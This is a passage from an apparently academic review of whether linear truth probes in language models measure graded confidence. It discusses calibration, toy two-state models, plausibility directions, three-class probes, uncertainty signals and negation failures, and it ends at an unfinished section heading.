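Suppose three statements score 1, 2 and 4. If only the order is meaningful, the scores show only that the model is more confident in each statement than in the one before it. If the distances are meaningful too, the gap in log-odds between the last two statements is twice the gap between the first two. Credences of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98 would fit this (with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$), but so would 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95 (with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$). Determining the credences therefore requires fixing both $a$ and $b$.

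The order of the scores is enough to predict which of two claims a model would rather look up. The distances between scores matter when measuring the effect of evidence. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so it should move the score equally far wherever the statement started. Reading a score of 0.83 as a credence, whatever the subject, requires a fixed conversion from scores to credences. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* requires less, because its threshold for belief applies only within one model, subject area and probe.

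In practice, a probe can order forecasts well but get the distances between them wrong. Sarfati and colleagues fitted several kinds of correctness probe to the same forecasting model. Probes that pooled the activations with learned weights were persistently overconfident, although they ranked forecasts as well as probes that used how the activations vary together. A constant error, like the one Villuri and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B's margins, changes neither the order nor the distances and affects only the conversion to probabilities.

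Probe scores may not even rank answers by the model's confidence when it confidently asserts a misconception, because the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* mostly ranked right answers above such misconceptions.

### A graded curve from a two-valued state

A smooth calibration curve doesn't establish any of the three versions of the hypothesis. The share of true statements can rise steadily with the score even if the model has no degrees of confidence beyond "yes" and "no."

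Suppose a model has just two states for statements, +1 for accepting and −1 for rejecting, and enters each equally often. Of the statements it accepts, 95% are true, and of those it rejects, 5% are. A probe returns the state plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. (The noise stands for features such as wording that shift the score without changing the state.) Among statements with score $s$, the share that are true is

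$$P(\text{true} \mid s) = 0.05 + \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-2s}}$$

where the fraction $1/(1+e^{-2s})$ is the chance that the state is +1. The formula gives 0.50 at $s = 0$, 0.71 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.84 at $s = 1$.

The curve is graded even though the model has only two states, accepting a statement or rejecting it. The model accepts 73% of the statements that score 0.5 and rejects the other 27%. The curve's value at that score, 0.71, is the average truth rate across all of these statements, and no statement puts the model into a state that corresponds to it. If the model's credences match its track record, they are 0.95 for statements it accepts and 0.05 for statements it rejects. If one statement scores 2 and another scores 0.5, there is a 72% chance that the model is in the same state for both, in which case the difference between their scores is pure noise.

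A histogram of the scores wouldn't show the two states either, because their bell curves are close enough together to merge into a single hump that peaks at 0.

A second model's credence might really follow the curve, so that it is 71% confident of every statement scoring 0.5. If its scores are distributed like the first model's, the two models produce identical data. A researcher can't tell them apart using only scores and truth labels, however many labelled statements she collects. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.80 that Miao and Ungar found between their probe's output and accuracy can't show whether the output measures the model's degree of confidence.

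A model's stated confidence can look more fine-grained than it is. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examined models partway through a computation on corrupted input. Their activations contained a clear signal of the corruption. The models stated their confidence on a numerical scale, but it effectively took only two values, depending on whether the output looked plausible.

### Tests for a graded state

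One test is to average a statement's score over several rewordings, since repeating the same sentence returns the same activation. If the noise in the two-state example is independent across 25 rewordings, averaging shrinks its standard deviation to 0.2. The averages then cluster around +1 and −1, with almost none between −0.4 and 0.4. In the second model, a statement that scores 0.5 keeps scoring about 0.5 when reworded, so the averages stay spread out. Averaging doesn't remove distortions that all the rewordings share. If the word "Paris" raises the score, it does so in every version of a sentence about Paris.

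Another test is to vary the evidence by known amounts. A prompt could report that one, two or three independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, say that a statement is true. Starting from even odds, a credence should rise to 0.80, 0.94 and 0.98. A two-state model would instead jump from one state to the other at some point. The researcher has to look at each statement separately, because if different statements jump after different numbers of witnesses, their average still climbs smoothly.

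Steering a model by graded amounts along the truth direction can test whether it uses the intermediate positions. If larger shifts made the model accept gradually worse odds on a statement, that would be evidence of graded credence. But a model without graded credence could easily pass this test too, because a network's outputs change continuously with its activations, and steering may produce intermediate positions that never occur in normal operation.

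Miao and Ungar steered by graded amounts along the direction for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy, and stated confidence rose roughly linearly with steering strength. Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B along a truth direction, which made correct answers more likely even after misleading sentences, but they report only one steering strength.

### Graded evidence in a model's output

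The most thorough test of this kind uses a model's output rather than a probe's score. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from research on perception in animals. (Kumaran also led the work on Gemma's stored ratings.) They showed two patches of visual noise to language models that accept images and asked which patch had the higher contrast, or showed two circles and asked which was larger. Such tasks let the experimenter set the strength of the evidence exactly. The study again measured the margin between the model's scores for the two answers.

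In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the signed margin rose linearly with the signed strength of the stimulus. Many kinds of signal would show this pattern, so the team tested two further predictions. They generated many images with the same contrast difference but different random noise, as a substitute for showing an animal the same stimulus repeatedly. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger margin were more often right.

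The strictest prediction is that as the evidence gets stronger, margins should shrink for wrong answers and grow for right ones, because a model that gets an easy image wrong should have favored the wrong answer only slightly. Plotted against evidence strength, the two lines diverge in a pattern called a folded X. On the contrast task, the slope was +8.08 for right answers and −1.11 for wrong ones.

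The pattern also appeared when the models compared the populations of two cities, a task that requires memory rather than vision. The image results largely held in three other models, though Gemma 3's margins on contrast errors stayed flat. With blurred pictures of more complex scenes, the margins on errors were flat or rose. Kumaran and colleagues regard that result as inconclusive because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it is unclear how the margins should change.

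These results suggest that positions along the truth direction have a meaningful order. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether the margin represents a probability or only the strength of the raw evidence. Finding out would require varying the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. If the margin represents a probability, a given margin should go with the same accuracy whether the evidence is reliable or unreliable. Checking this would test whether a fixed conversion from margin to probability holds.

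A follow-up experiment suggests that the models are better at using the order of the margins than at converting margins into probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues told Qwen to withhold any answer on the contrast task that had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 88% of its answers. Of those it kept, 99.95% were correct, and its choices agreed 92% of the time with a rule of withholding the answers with the smallest margins. But 91% of the withheld answers were also correct, so an agent that knew its chances and followed the instruction would have kept most of them.

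The two-state example could also pass these tests. Suppose stronger evidence raises the probability of the correct state from 50% to 90%. The score's average distance from 0 then rises from 1.17 to 1.27 when the score is on the correct side and falls from 1.17 to 0.81 when it is on the wrong side, producing a folded X. The margin determines the model's answer, so whatever makes it vary also affects what the model does, whereas the variation in a probe score may exist only in the probe. The same experiments on a truth probe would therefore need a behavioural measure, such as which answers the model withholds.

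### What training rewards

An explanation of why models develop truth directions might indicate whether to expect position along them to measure degree of confidence. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, each training text contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris". A single hidden bit determines whether both attributes are correct or both are random.

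The trained network infers the bit by comparing the attribute it has memorized for the first subject with the attribute in the text. If the two match, their representations largely cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. Normalization, a standard step, then rescales all vectors to the same length. This amplifies whatever else the shorter vector contains, including the prediction of the second attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently after a true statement. In the toy model, true and false texts become linearly separable only after normalization.

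Degrees of confidence would hardly improve the model's predictions in this process. In the main experiment, 99% of the texts were true, and there were 512 possible attributes. The probability that a text is of the true kind is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 0.01/512), or 0.99998, after a correct first attribute, and 0 after an incorrect one. A state with only two values does nearly as well as possible, and it still produces a truth direction. So finding such a direction in a large model is no evidence that the model has graded confidence.

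Falsehoods cluster only loosely in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. If a model can only estimate that the rest of a passage is reliable with probability $p$, its best prediction depends on the value of $p$, not just on whether $p$ is above one-half. Training on such text would reward a graded estimate, though the toy model doesn't show that networks learn one.

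The mechanism suggests another source of gradation, because how much cancels depends on how strongly the network has stored the link between subject and attribute. This strength is the same for every fact in the mathematical version of the toy model, but it presumably varies in a large model. Position along the truth direction might then reflect how firmly the model has memorized a fact. That could be a reasonable kind of confidence, or the position could mostly measure how often the training text repeated the fact.

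### Probable, improbable and impossible events

Better evidence for graded positions comes from research on plausibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used sentences about four kinds of events: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between activations for matched sentences to get a vector. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors sorted new sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did, and often much better.

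They then used positions along three of the vectors to predict what share of people would call an event possible. Their examples include these, with predictions based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Someone is about to stay awake for | Prediction from activations | Prediction from sentence probability | Share of people who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 5 days | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
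| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The scale of the 0.67 comes from a logistic model fitted to people's answers, much as a truth probe's scale comes from labels. The 0.53 means that about half the participants said "possible", not that each was half sure.

The order of sentences along the direction is more informative. Lepori and colleagues built their vectors from category labels alone, yet position along the vector from probable to improbable closely tracked people's ratings of how likely the events were. Differences between the categories could produce this correlation even if position within a category meant nothing. But the sentences that fell between the clusters also tended to be the ones people disagreed about. Random noise in a two-valued readout wouldn't put those sentences in the middle, so this is fairly good evidence that intermediate positions are meaningful.

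It is less clear that these positions measure degrees of confidence. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people easily distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated the likelihood of both at practically zero. Replacing "fire" (impossible) with "yesterday" (inconceivable) therefore changes the position without changing the probability. Position along that vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to imagine. Lepori and colleagues needed all three vectors for the most finely graded set of human judgements, so no single vector captured plausibility.

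Models may also need more than one direction to represent truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compares the direction that picks out true statements with the direction that picks out false ones. If they were exact opposites, a measure called effective rank would be 1, but for the paper's main probe it was 1.93 out of a possible 2. Part of this difference may come from the third class of statements, which are neither true nor false. If the three classes formed an equilateral triangle, the direction from the other two classes to "true" would be 120 degrees from the corresponding direction to "false", not 180, even if true and false statements separated perfectly along one side. Bao and colleagues found that some models lack a consistent truth direction, so those models have no position along it to interpret as confidence.

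### Familiarity, frequency, typicality and phrasing

A statement can lie far along the truth direction for reasons unrelated to confidence. "Paris is in France" may score higher than "Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso" because the names are more familiar, and "Dogs are mammals" higher than "Aardvarks are mammals" because "dogs" is a more common word. "A robin is a bird" may score higher than "A penguin is a bird" because robins are more typical birds, even though anyone who knows about birds is certain of both.

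Familiarity is especially hard to rule out, because models have usually learned more about familiar things and should be more confident about them, even if they represent familiarity separately from truth. Kumaran and colleagues describe a model that has to judge which of two items appeared more often during an experiment. If the model can't distinguish this from how often the items appeared in training, its signal adds the two frequencies together. It might then calculate its confidence correctly from that total, when it should have used only the frequency in the experiment.

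Negation offers a partial check. Suppose a statement's score is the sum of a part $t$ that reflects confidence and a part $f$ that reflects familiar words. Ideally, negating the statement reverses $t$ and leaves $f$ alone:

$$s(P) = t + f \qquad\qquad s(\text{not } P) = -t + f$$

If the scores are 2.5 and −1.5, then $t$ is 2 and $f$ is 0.5. The check fails if familiarity multiplies the distance instead of adding to it, because a familiar statement and its negation then both move outwards, as they would if the model were more confident. Choosing sentences carefully can reduce the effect of word frequency. Lepori and colleagues built their vectors from four kinds of sentence that, by one estimate, occur about equally often in ordinary text.

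The phrasing of claims can by itself put probe scores in a convincing order. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, fitted probes to 22 language models to predict the strength of evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale. In every model the scores rose with the actual grade, with a median rank correlation of 0.37. Because phrasing could produce this pattern, the correlation alone doesn't show that the models represent how well supported each claim is.

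But a classifier that only counted words and word fragments had an AUROC of 78.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a median of 71.8 for the probes. Adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. Probes fitted on two of the three grading systems in the data performed at chance on the third. The smallest model gave the best results, which would be surprising if the probes were detecting medical knowledge. Steering along the direction by graded amounts changed the models' stated certainty no more than steering along a random direction did.

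The same data show that a direction for one graded quantity can appear to measure another when the two are correlated. In the full collection, claims with strong evidence tended to be true, and the direction for evidence strength separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 84.2. When Tayebi Arasteh selected claims so that evidence strength and truth were unrelated, the AUROC fell to 50.4, which is chance. Familiarity and confidence also go together on ordinary facts, so a truth probe whose scores rise with confidence there would need to be tested on claims where the two are unrelated before its distances could count as degrees of confidence.

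## Uncertainty represented separately from truth value

Even a truth probe that familiar words and phrasing didn't mislead could return 0.5 for very different reasons:

| Reason for the 0.5 | Example | Sign that this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | A fair coin will land heads tomorrow | Further reading leaves the score at 0.5 |
| No evidence | A town the model has never come across has a railway station | A single timetable moves the score a long way |
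| No truth value | The present king of France is bald | The model rejects both the statement and its negation |
| Noise in the probe | A well-known fact in an odd wording | The model answers firmly, and rewording changes the score |

For both the coin and the town, 0.5 may be the right credence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. No extra context or training data would improve on a prediction of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. A model with access to a search engine should look up only the town, but a score of 0.5 for each doesn't distinguish the two cases.

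### Balance and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed the difference between the balance of evidence and its weight in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The balance is how far the evidence favours one side, and the weight is how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can add weight without changing the balance.

Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Nobody has ever tossed a second coin, and its chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If every possible chance of heads was equally likely at the start for both coins, the credence that the next toss lands heads, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, is

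$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

The credence in heads starts at 0.5 for both coins. If each then lands heads once, the credence rises to 502/1,003, or about 0.5005, for the well-tested coin and to 2/3 for the untested one.

An agent with precise credences can therefore represent the weight of its evidence in how those credences would change with new evidence. Some philosophers think this isn't enough. James Joyce argued in "How Probabilities Reflect Evidence" (2005) that when evidence is limited, an agent should often have an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities rather than a single one. For the railway station, the set might run from 0.1 to 0.9.

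Adam Elga objected in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) that an agent with an imprecise credence can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet loses £10 if the town has a station and wins £15 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees £5. But the first bet has an expected value of −£7.50 at a probability of 0.9, and the second has the same expected value at 0.1, so an agent whose credence includes both probabilities may decline each bet in turn. On either view, the probe's 0.5 doesn't show how wide the set of probabilities is or how the credence would respond to new evidence.

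### A third class

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tries to add the missing information with a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). The probe has three parts, which separate true statements from all others, false statements from all others, and statements that are neither from all others. Each part examines every token of a sentence, not just the last. An initial fitting finds the tokens that best mark out its class. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can count, because the words before it don't yet claim anything. A further fitting treats the selected tokens as the positive examples. The probe then rescales the three scores to $z_k$ and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

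$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}+e^{z_{\text{neither}}}}$$

In principle, a three-class probe could distinguish the statement about the coin from the one about the town. It might give the coin statement 0.45 for true, 0.45 for false and 0.10 for neither, and the town statement 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. A two-class probe that reported only the balance between true and false would return 0.5 for both.

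The paper tested several probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-class probes often confidently classified statements about invented places as true or false, even when they could abstain. Three-class probes did much better. A three-class SVM that read only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the subject used for fitting. Much of the gain therefore came from having a third class, though sAwMIL generalized better to new subjects.

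The third class is harder to interpret. The paper counts a statement as "neither" when the model's support for it and for its negation both fall below a threshold. If support is an ordinary probability and the thresholds are 0.8, the fair coin also counts as "neither", with 0.5 on each side. Support can distinguish the coin from the town only if the two values needn't add up to 1, so that the town can have almost no support on either side. The paper rejects the assumption that they add up to 1, but its "neither" statements are all about invented things, so the results don't show how the probe would classify a statement about the coin.

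The invented names also combine two of the reasons for a score of 0.5, a lack of truth value and a lack of evidence. A claim about the invented city of Staakess has no truth value, but to a model Staakess is just like a real town that never appeared in its training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, which uses the same probe, interprets "neither" as suspended belief. That reading fits a lack of evidence better than a lack of truth value. It is also unknown whether models use the "neither" signal, because the steering experiments in *The Trilemma of Truth* moved activations only along directions for truth.

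### Familiar and unfamiliar fictions

Researchers can use fiction to separate a lack of evidence from a lack of truth value. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, although no such city exists. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests whether statements about familiar fiction like this destabilize a model's judgements about real facts more or less than statements about unfamiliar invented entities, such as the city of Norminsk.

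They ran the test in two ways on 21 models, with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. In the behavioural version, they put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked the model whether the true one was correct. They counted a retraction if the model had called the statement true on its own but no longer did after the added statements. For cities, the median retraction rate was 27% after fictional statements and 51% to 53% after invented ones. For word meanings, it was 34% after fictional statements and 49% to 67% after invented ones.

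In the other version, they refitted sAwMIL with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, then measured the share of factually true statements that the new probe no longer classified as true. This share stayed below 8% in every subject. The language model and its activations did not change, so this version measures how much the probe depends on its labels rather than how firmly the model believes anything.

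The behavioural results concern the familiarity of the added text, not of the belief under test, so they don't show that models hold beliefs about familiar things more firmly. An exploratory analysis is more relevant to that question. It found that the retracted truths often involved rare concepts (in 15 of the 21 models) or technical terms (in 12), as we would expect if models more easily retract beliefs that have little evidence behind them. But "neither true nor false" was one of the permitted answers and counted as a retraction, so a hundred lines of nonsense may simply have made that answer more likely.

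### Recognizing a name and knowing the facts

A model might track how much it knows about a subject by registering whether it recognizes the name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into many components, only a few of them active at once, and found separate features for known and unknown entities. Steering with these features changed whether models declined to answer or made something up.

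In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) compared this kind of recognition with actual knowledge in four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category, and recorded activations before the models began to answer. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Odd spelling in the invented names can't explain this kind of success, because a simple, label-free measure of how concentrated the activation is in a few neurons also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

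Even the smallest model recognized names almost perfectly, but the largest answered correctly five times out of five for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Under more lenient grading, the counts were 33 and 6. A typical error was to identify a footballer correctly and then credit him with a title he never won. Recognizing a name is therefore a poor proxy for the weight of evidence behind a particular claim about that person.

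A probe can easily read whether a name is familiar to these models, but their answers barely reflected that signal either. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged, although a third of the questions were about people who don't exist.

### Shared components for uncertainty and accuracy

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against a separate uncertainty signal. It tests whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the model's uncertainty about that answer. It measures uncertainty with a correctness probe, which reads the last layer at the end of a question and predicts what share of 32 sampled answers will be right. The study covers eight models and five datasets, mostly tests of factual recall.

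In one experiment, causal tracing, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", then restored the model's original activations at one location at a time. At each location they measured how far the probability of the right answer, $m$, and the probe's output, $p$, recovered. If the same parts are responsible for both, the two should recover in proportion:

$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}}-m_{\text{blanked}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{blanked}}} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{blanked}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{blanked}}}$$

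Suppose blanking lowers $m$ from 0.9 to 0.1 and $p$ from 0.8 to 0.2. If restoring one location raises $m$ to 0.5, it should raise $p$ to 0.5 too. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in $m$ in most cases.

Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole attention or feed-forward layers, one at a time. The change in the probe's output predicted the loss of accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variance. Switching off random sets of layers gave similar results. They conclude that the components for answering and for uncertainty are "largely, albeit not entirely, the same".

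This counts against the idea that a correctness probe mainly reads something like name recognition, computed elsewhere in the model. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty and truth share a single signal, because one layer can compute many things. The largely separate information Miao and Ungar found about accuracy and stated confidence could come from the same layers. The causal tracing also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, including its confident errors, where confidence and truth differ most.

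*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) looked at a finer scale. It sorted answers by whether they were right and whether the model was confident, then used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with uncertainty and error. Some features were associated only with uncertainty, some only with error, and some with both. Suppressing the uncertainty features severely reduced accuracy, so the model uses them for more than representing uncertainty. This fits Teplica and colleagues' results fairly well, since uncertainty and accuracy can depend on the same mechanisms and still have distinct features.

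### Checking an answer after giving it

Teplica and colleagues probe the model before it answers. A model may also assess its answer after completing it, much as people can recognize that a name they have just said is wrong even when they can't recall the right one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this assessment adds information beyond the model's confidence when it produced the answer.

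Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. When shown each answer again later, it judged whether the answer was correct and gave a second answer. It endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Among the wrong answers, the log probability of the answer's tokens predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a linear probe at the line break after the answer, where earlier work had found Gemma's stored rating, reached 0.96.

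The researchers fitted this probe to the model's own verdicts rather than to the facts, so it avoids the main objection to truth labels. However, its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "Y" over "N", so it largely predicts the verdict the model is about to give. More surprisingly, line-break activations also helped predict whether a changed answer would be right. Their AUROC was only 0.61, but the model's outward signals did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.77 for the activations and 0.57 for the outward signals.

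Kumaran and colleagues then scrambled the answer in the prompt, which almost abolished Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the activations at some later positions recovered none of it, although the verdict could be decoded with probes there too. Removing only the line-break activation did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

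The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction of a probe for whether the model knew the answer, with a cosine of 0.007. Unrelated directions would give a similar result, since the cosine of two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions is typically within about 0.014 of zero. The line-break signal still helped predict which answers the model would change, and which changes would succeed, after controlling for the knowledge probe. This is better evidence than the cosine that the signal carries separate information.

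These results are compatible with those of Teplica and colleagues. A model's uncertainty before it answers may be part of retrieving a fact, and the completed answer may then allow a further check. The signal after the answer is more useful for measuring credence because it concerns a definite proposition, such as that York is the right answer.

### Confidence neurons and semantic entropy

Researchers in 2024 found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that adjust a model's confidence in its next token. Kumaran and colleagues, in their work on stated confidence, describe some of these neurons as acting through normalization to lower the model's confidence. In effect, they shrink all the token scores together. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 without changing their order.

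*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the three most important such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by over 3%, while its prediction loss changed by only 0.1%. The model's confidence in the next token is therefore controlled partly separately from how well it predicts that token. But a model can be unsure of the next word merely because there are several ways to phrase the same fact.

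Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and computes

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of group $j$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. Probes introduced in 2024 predict this quantity from a single activation, which saves the cost of sampling. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) adapts them to computer code by grouping programs according to what they do, and it fits probes to activations from both before and after the model writes its solution.

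The labels for such a probe come from the model rather than an answer key, so it detects misconceptions poorly but may be a better guide to confidence. On *TruthfulQA*, *The Confidence Manifold* found that semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and separated them with an AUC of only 0.58. Confidently asserted misconceptions would produce this result. But semantic entropy can't distinguish the coin from the town, because a model that guesses about either will give inconsistent answers.

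*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers a hint that models represent the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Probes fitted on models made artificially ignorant outperformed an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, compared with only 8 for probes fitted on ambiguous questions. That difference could easily be due to chance, and an ambiguous question isn't quite the same as a coin toss.

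### A credence computed from two signals

If a model represents uncertainty separately, its credence might depend on two signals. Let $t$ measure the direction of the evidence and $r$ how much the model relies on it, and suppose the log-odds of the credence are $r \times t$. With $t = 2$, the credence is 0.88 if $r$ is 1 and 0.62 if $r$ is 0.25. With $t = -2$, the credences for the same values of $r$ are 0.12 and 0.38.

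A linear truth probe can't reproduce these credences even if the activation contains both $t$ and $r$. Its score has the form $at + br + c$, so a rise in $r$ always moves the score in the same direction, when it should raise the score if the evidence favours the statement and lower it if the evidence is against. If all four cases are equally common and the credences match the frequency of truth, the best fit sets $b$ to 0. The probe then returns 0.75 when $t$ is 2 and 0.25 when $t$ is −2. These outputs are perfectly calibrated, yet each differs from the model's credence by 0.13.

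But $r$ might affect only how readily the model looks something up or revises its credence, as weight does for the two coins, and not the credence at a given moment. A truth probe could then read the whole credence and miss only how stable it is. To find out, a researcher could steer the uncertainty signal while holding the truth signal fixed, and offer the model bets. If the odds it accepts move towards even, the credence depends on both signals. If the odds stay the same and the model looks things up more often, the uncertainty signal represents the weight of the evidence.

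## Different probes, layers and prompts give different numbers

When two signals vary independently, the training data at least determine how much weight a linear probe should give to each. When two features always coincide, the data leave this open. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both are +1 for every true training statement and −1 for every false one. Probe A gives $x_1$ a weight of 4 and ignores $x_2$, and probe B does the reverse. Both return 0.98 for every true training statement and 0.02 for every false one. For a new statement with $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, they return

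$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4\times 0.5}} = 0.88 \qquad\qquad p_B = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4\times 0.1}} = 0.60$$

The training results give no reason to prefer either number, because the two probes have the same accuracy, log loss and calibration curve. They would also score the same on held-out statements of the same kind. Any other pair of weights that add up to 4 fits the training data equally well. For example, weights of 12 and −8 give 0.99 for the new statement, and weights of −4 and 8 give 0.23.

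Regularization breaks the tie by choosing the smallest weights, 2 and 2, which give 0.77. But that choice depends on the scale of the features. If the model stored the second feature at twice the size, the smallest weights would be 0.8 and 1.6, and the output would be 0.67. A researcher who rescales both features to the same spread gets 0.77 again. Not all researchers rescale, and their reasons have nothing to do with what the model believes.

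### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes can fail on sentences containing "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method for a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, fitted six probes on ordinary statements, and tested them on negated statements about subjects outside the training data, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly after the researchers added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with several hundred labelled negations on another subject.

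*Truth is Universal* (2024) attributes such failures to two directions in the activations. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $q$ be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. One direction carries $t$ and the other carries $t \times q$. The two are equal in affirmative sentences, so a probe fitted only on those can use either. For "The city of Paris is not in Australia", $t$ is +1 and $t \times q$ is −1. With a weight of 4, a probe that uses only the first direction returns 0.98 for this sentence, and a probe that uses only the second returns 0.02. A probe that weights them equally returns 0.5 for every negated sentence, and in practice its accuracy on them would be close to chance. The paper's classifier, which uses both directions, sorts simple statements into true and false with 94% accuracy.

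Bao and colleagues reply that the problem is mostly in the language models. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If a simple probe fitted on affirmative statements also works on negated ones, the model must represent truth in much the same way in both.

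The trend with capability is persuasive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe that reached 0.55 would pass while barely separating true negations from false ones. They also read each model at a single layer, the 12th for Llama-3.1-8B and the 13th for its Instruct version. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the direction that flips with negation and how much lies along the general one. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. Some of the failures in weaker models may therefore come from reading them a few layers too early.

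### Layers, tasks and instructions

A difference between layers isn't always a problem for reading scores as credences, because an early layer, such as layer 7, may come before the model has finished evaluating the statement. The problem is that the model finishes evaluating different statements at different layers. Poulis and colleagues tested claims about cities, equations with one to three operations, and counting claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only much later for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. At layer 12, where facts about cities were already easy to classify, the AUROC for one-step equations was about 0.65.

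Using a late layer doesn't solve this, because the direction also depends on the task. At layer 25, a probe fitted on counting claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. But some probes transferred very well. One fitted on one-step equations averaged 0.96 on claims about cities, even though the two subjects share almost no vocabulary. This makes it unlikely that each probe had merely found a quirk of its own training set.

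The wording around a statement also affects the fitted probe. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare sentence with the same sentence preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple claims about cities, the probe directions fitted on the two versions were almost perpendicular. In some layers, probes fitted on bare sentences lost much of their accuracy when applied to the instructed ones, so the two probes' outputs often differed. But directions fitted with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. Perhaps the model evaluates a claim more fully when asked to. If so, each probe may correctly measure a different state, and a researcher has to decide whether the state before or after the request counts as the model's credence.

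Poulis and colleagues compared AUROCs and angles, but not the outputs for individual statements. Probes can agree on which statements are true and still give different credences, so showing that they agree on credences would require a table of many probes' outputs for the same propositions.

### Probes fitted without labels

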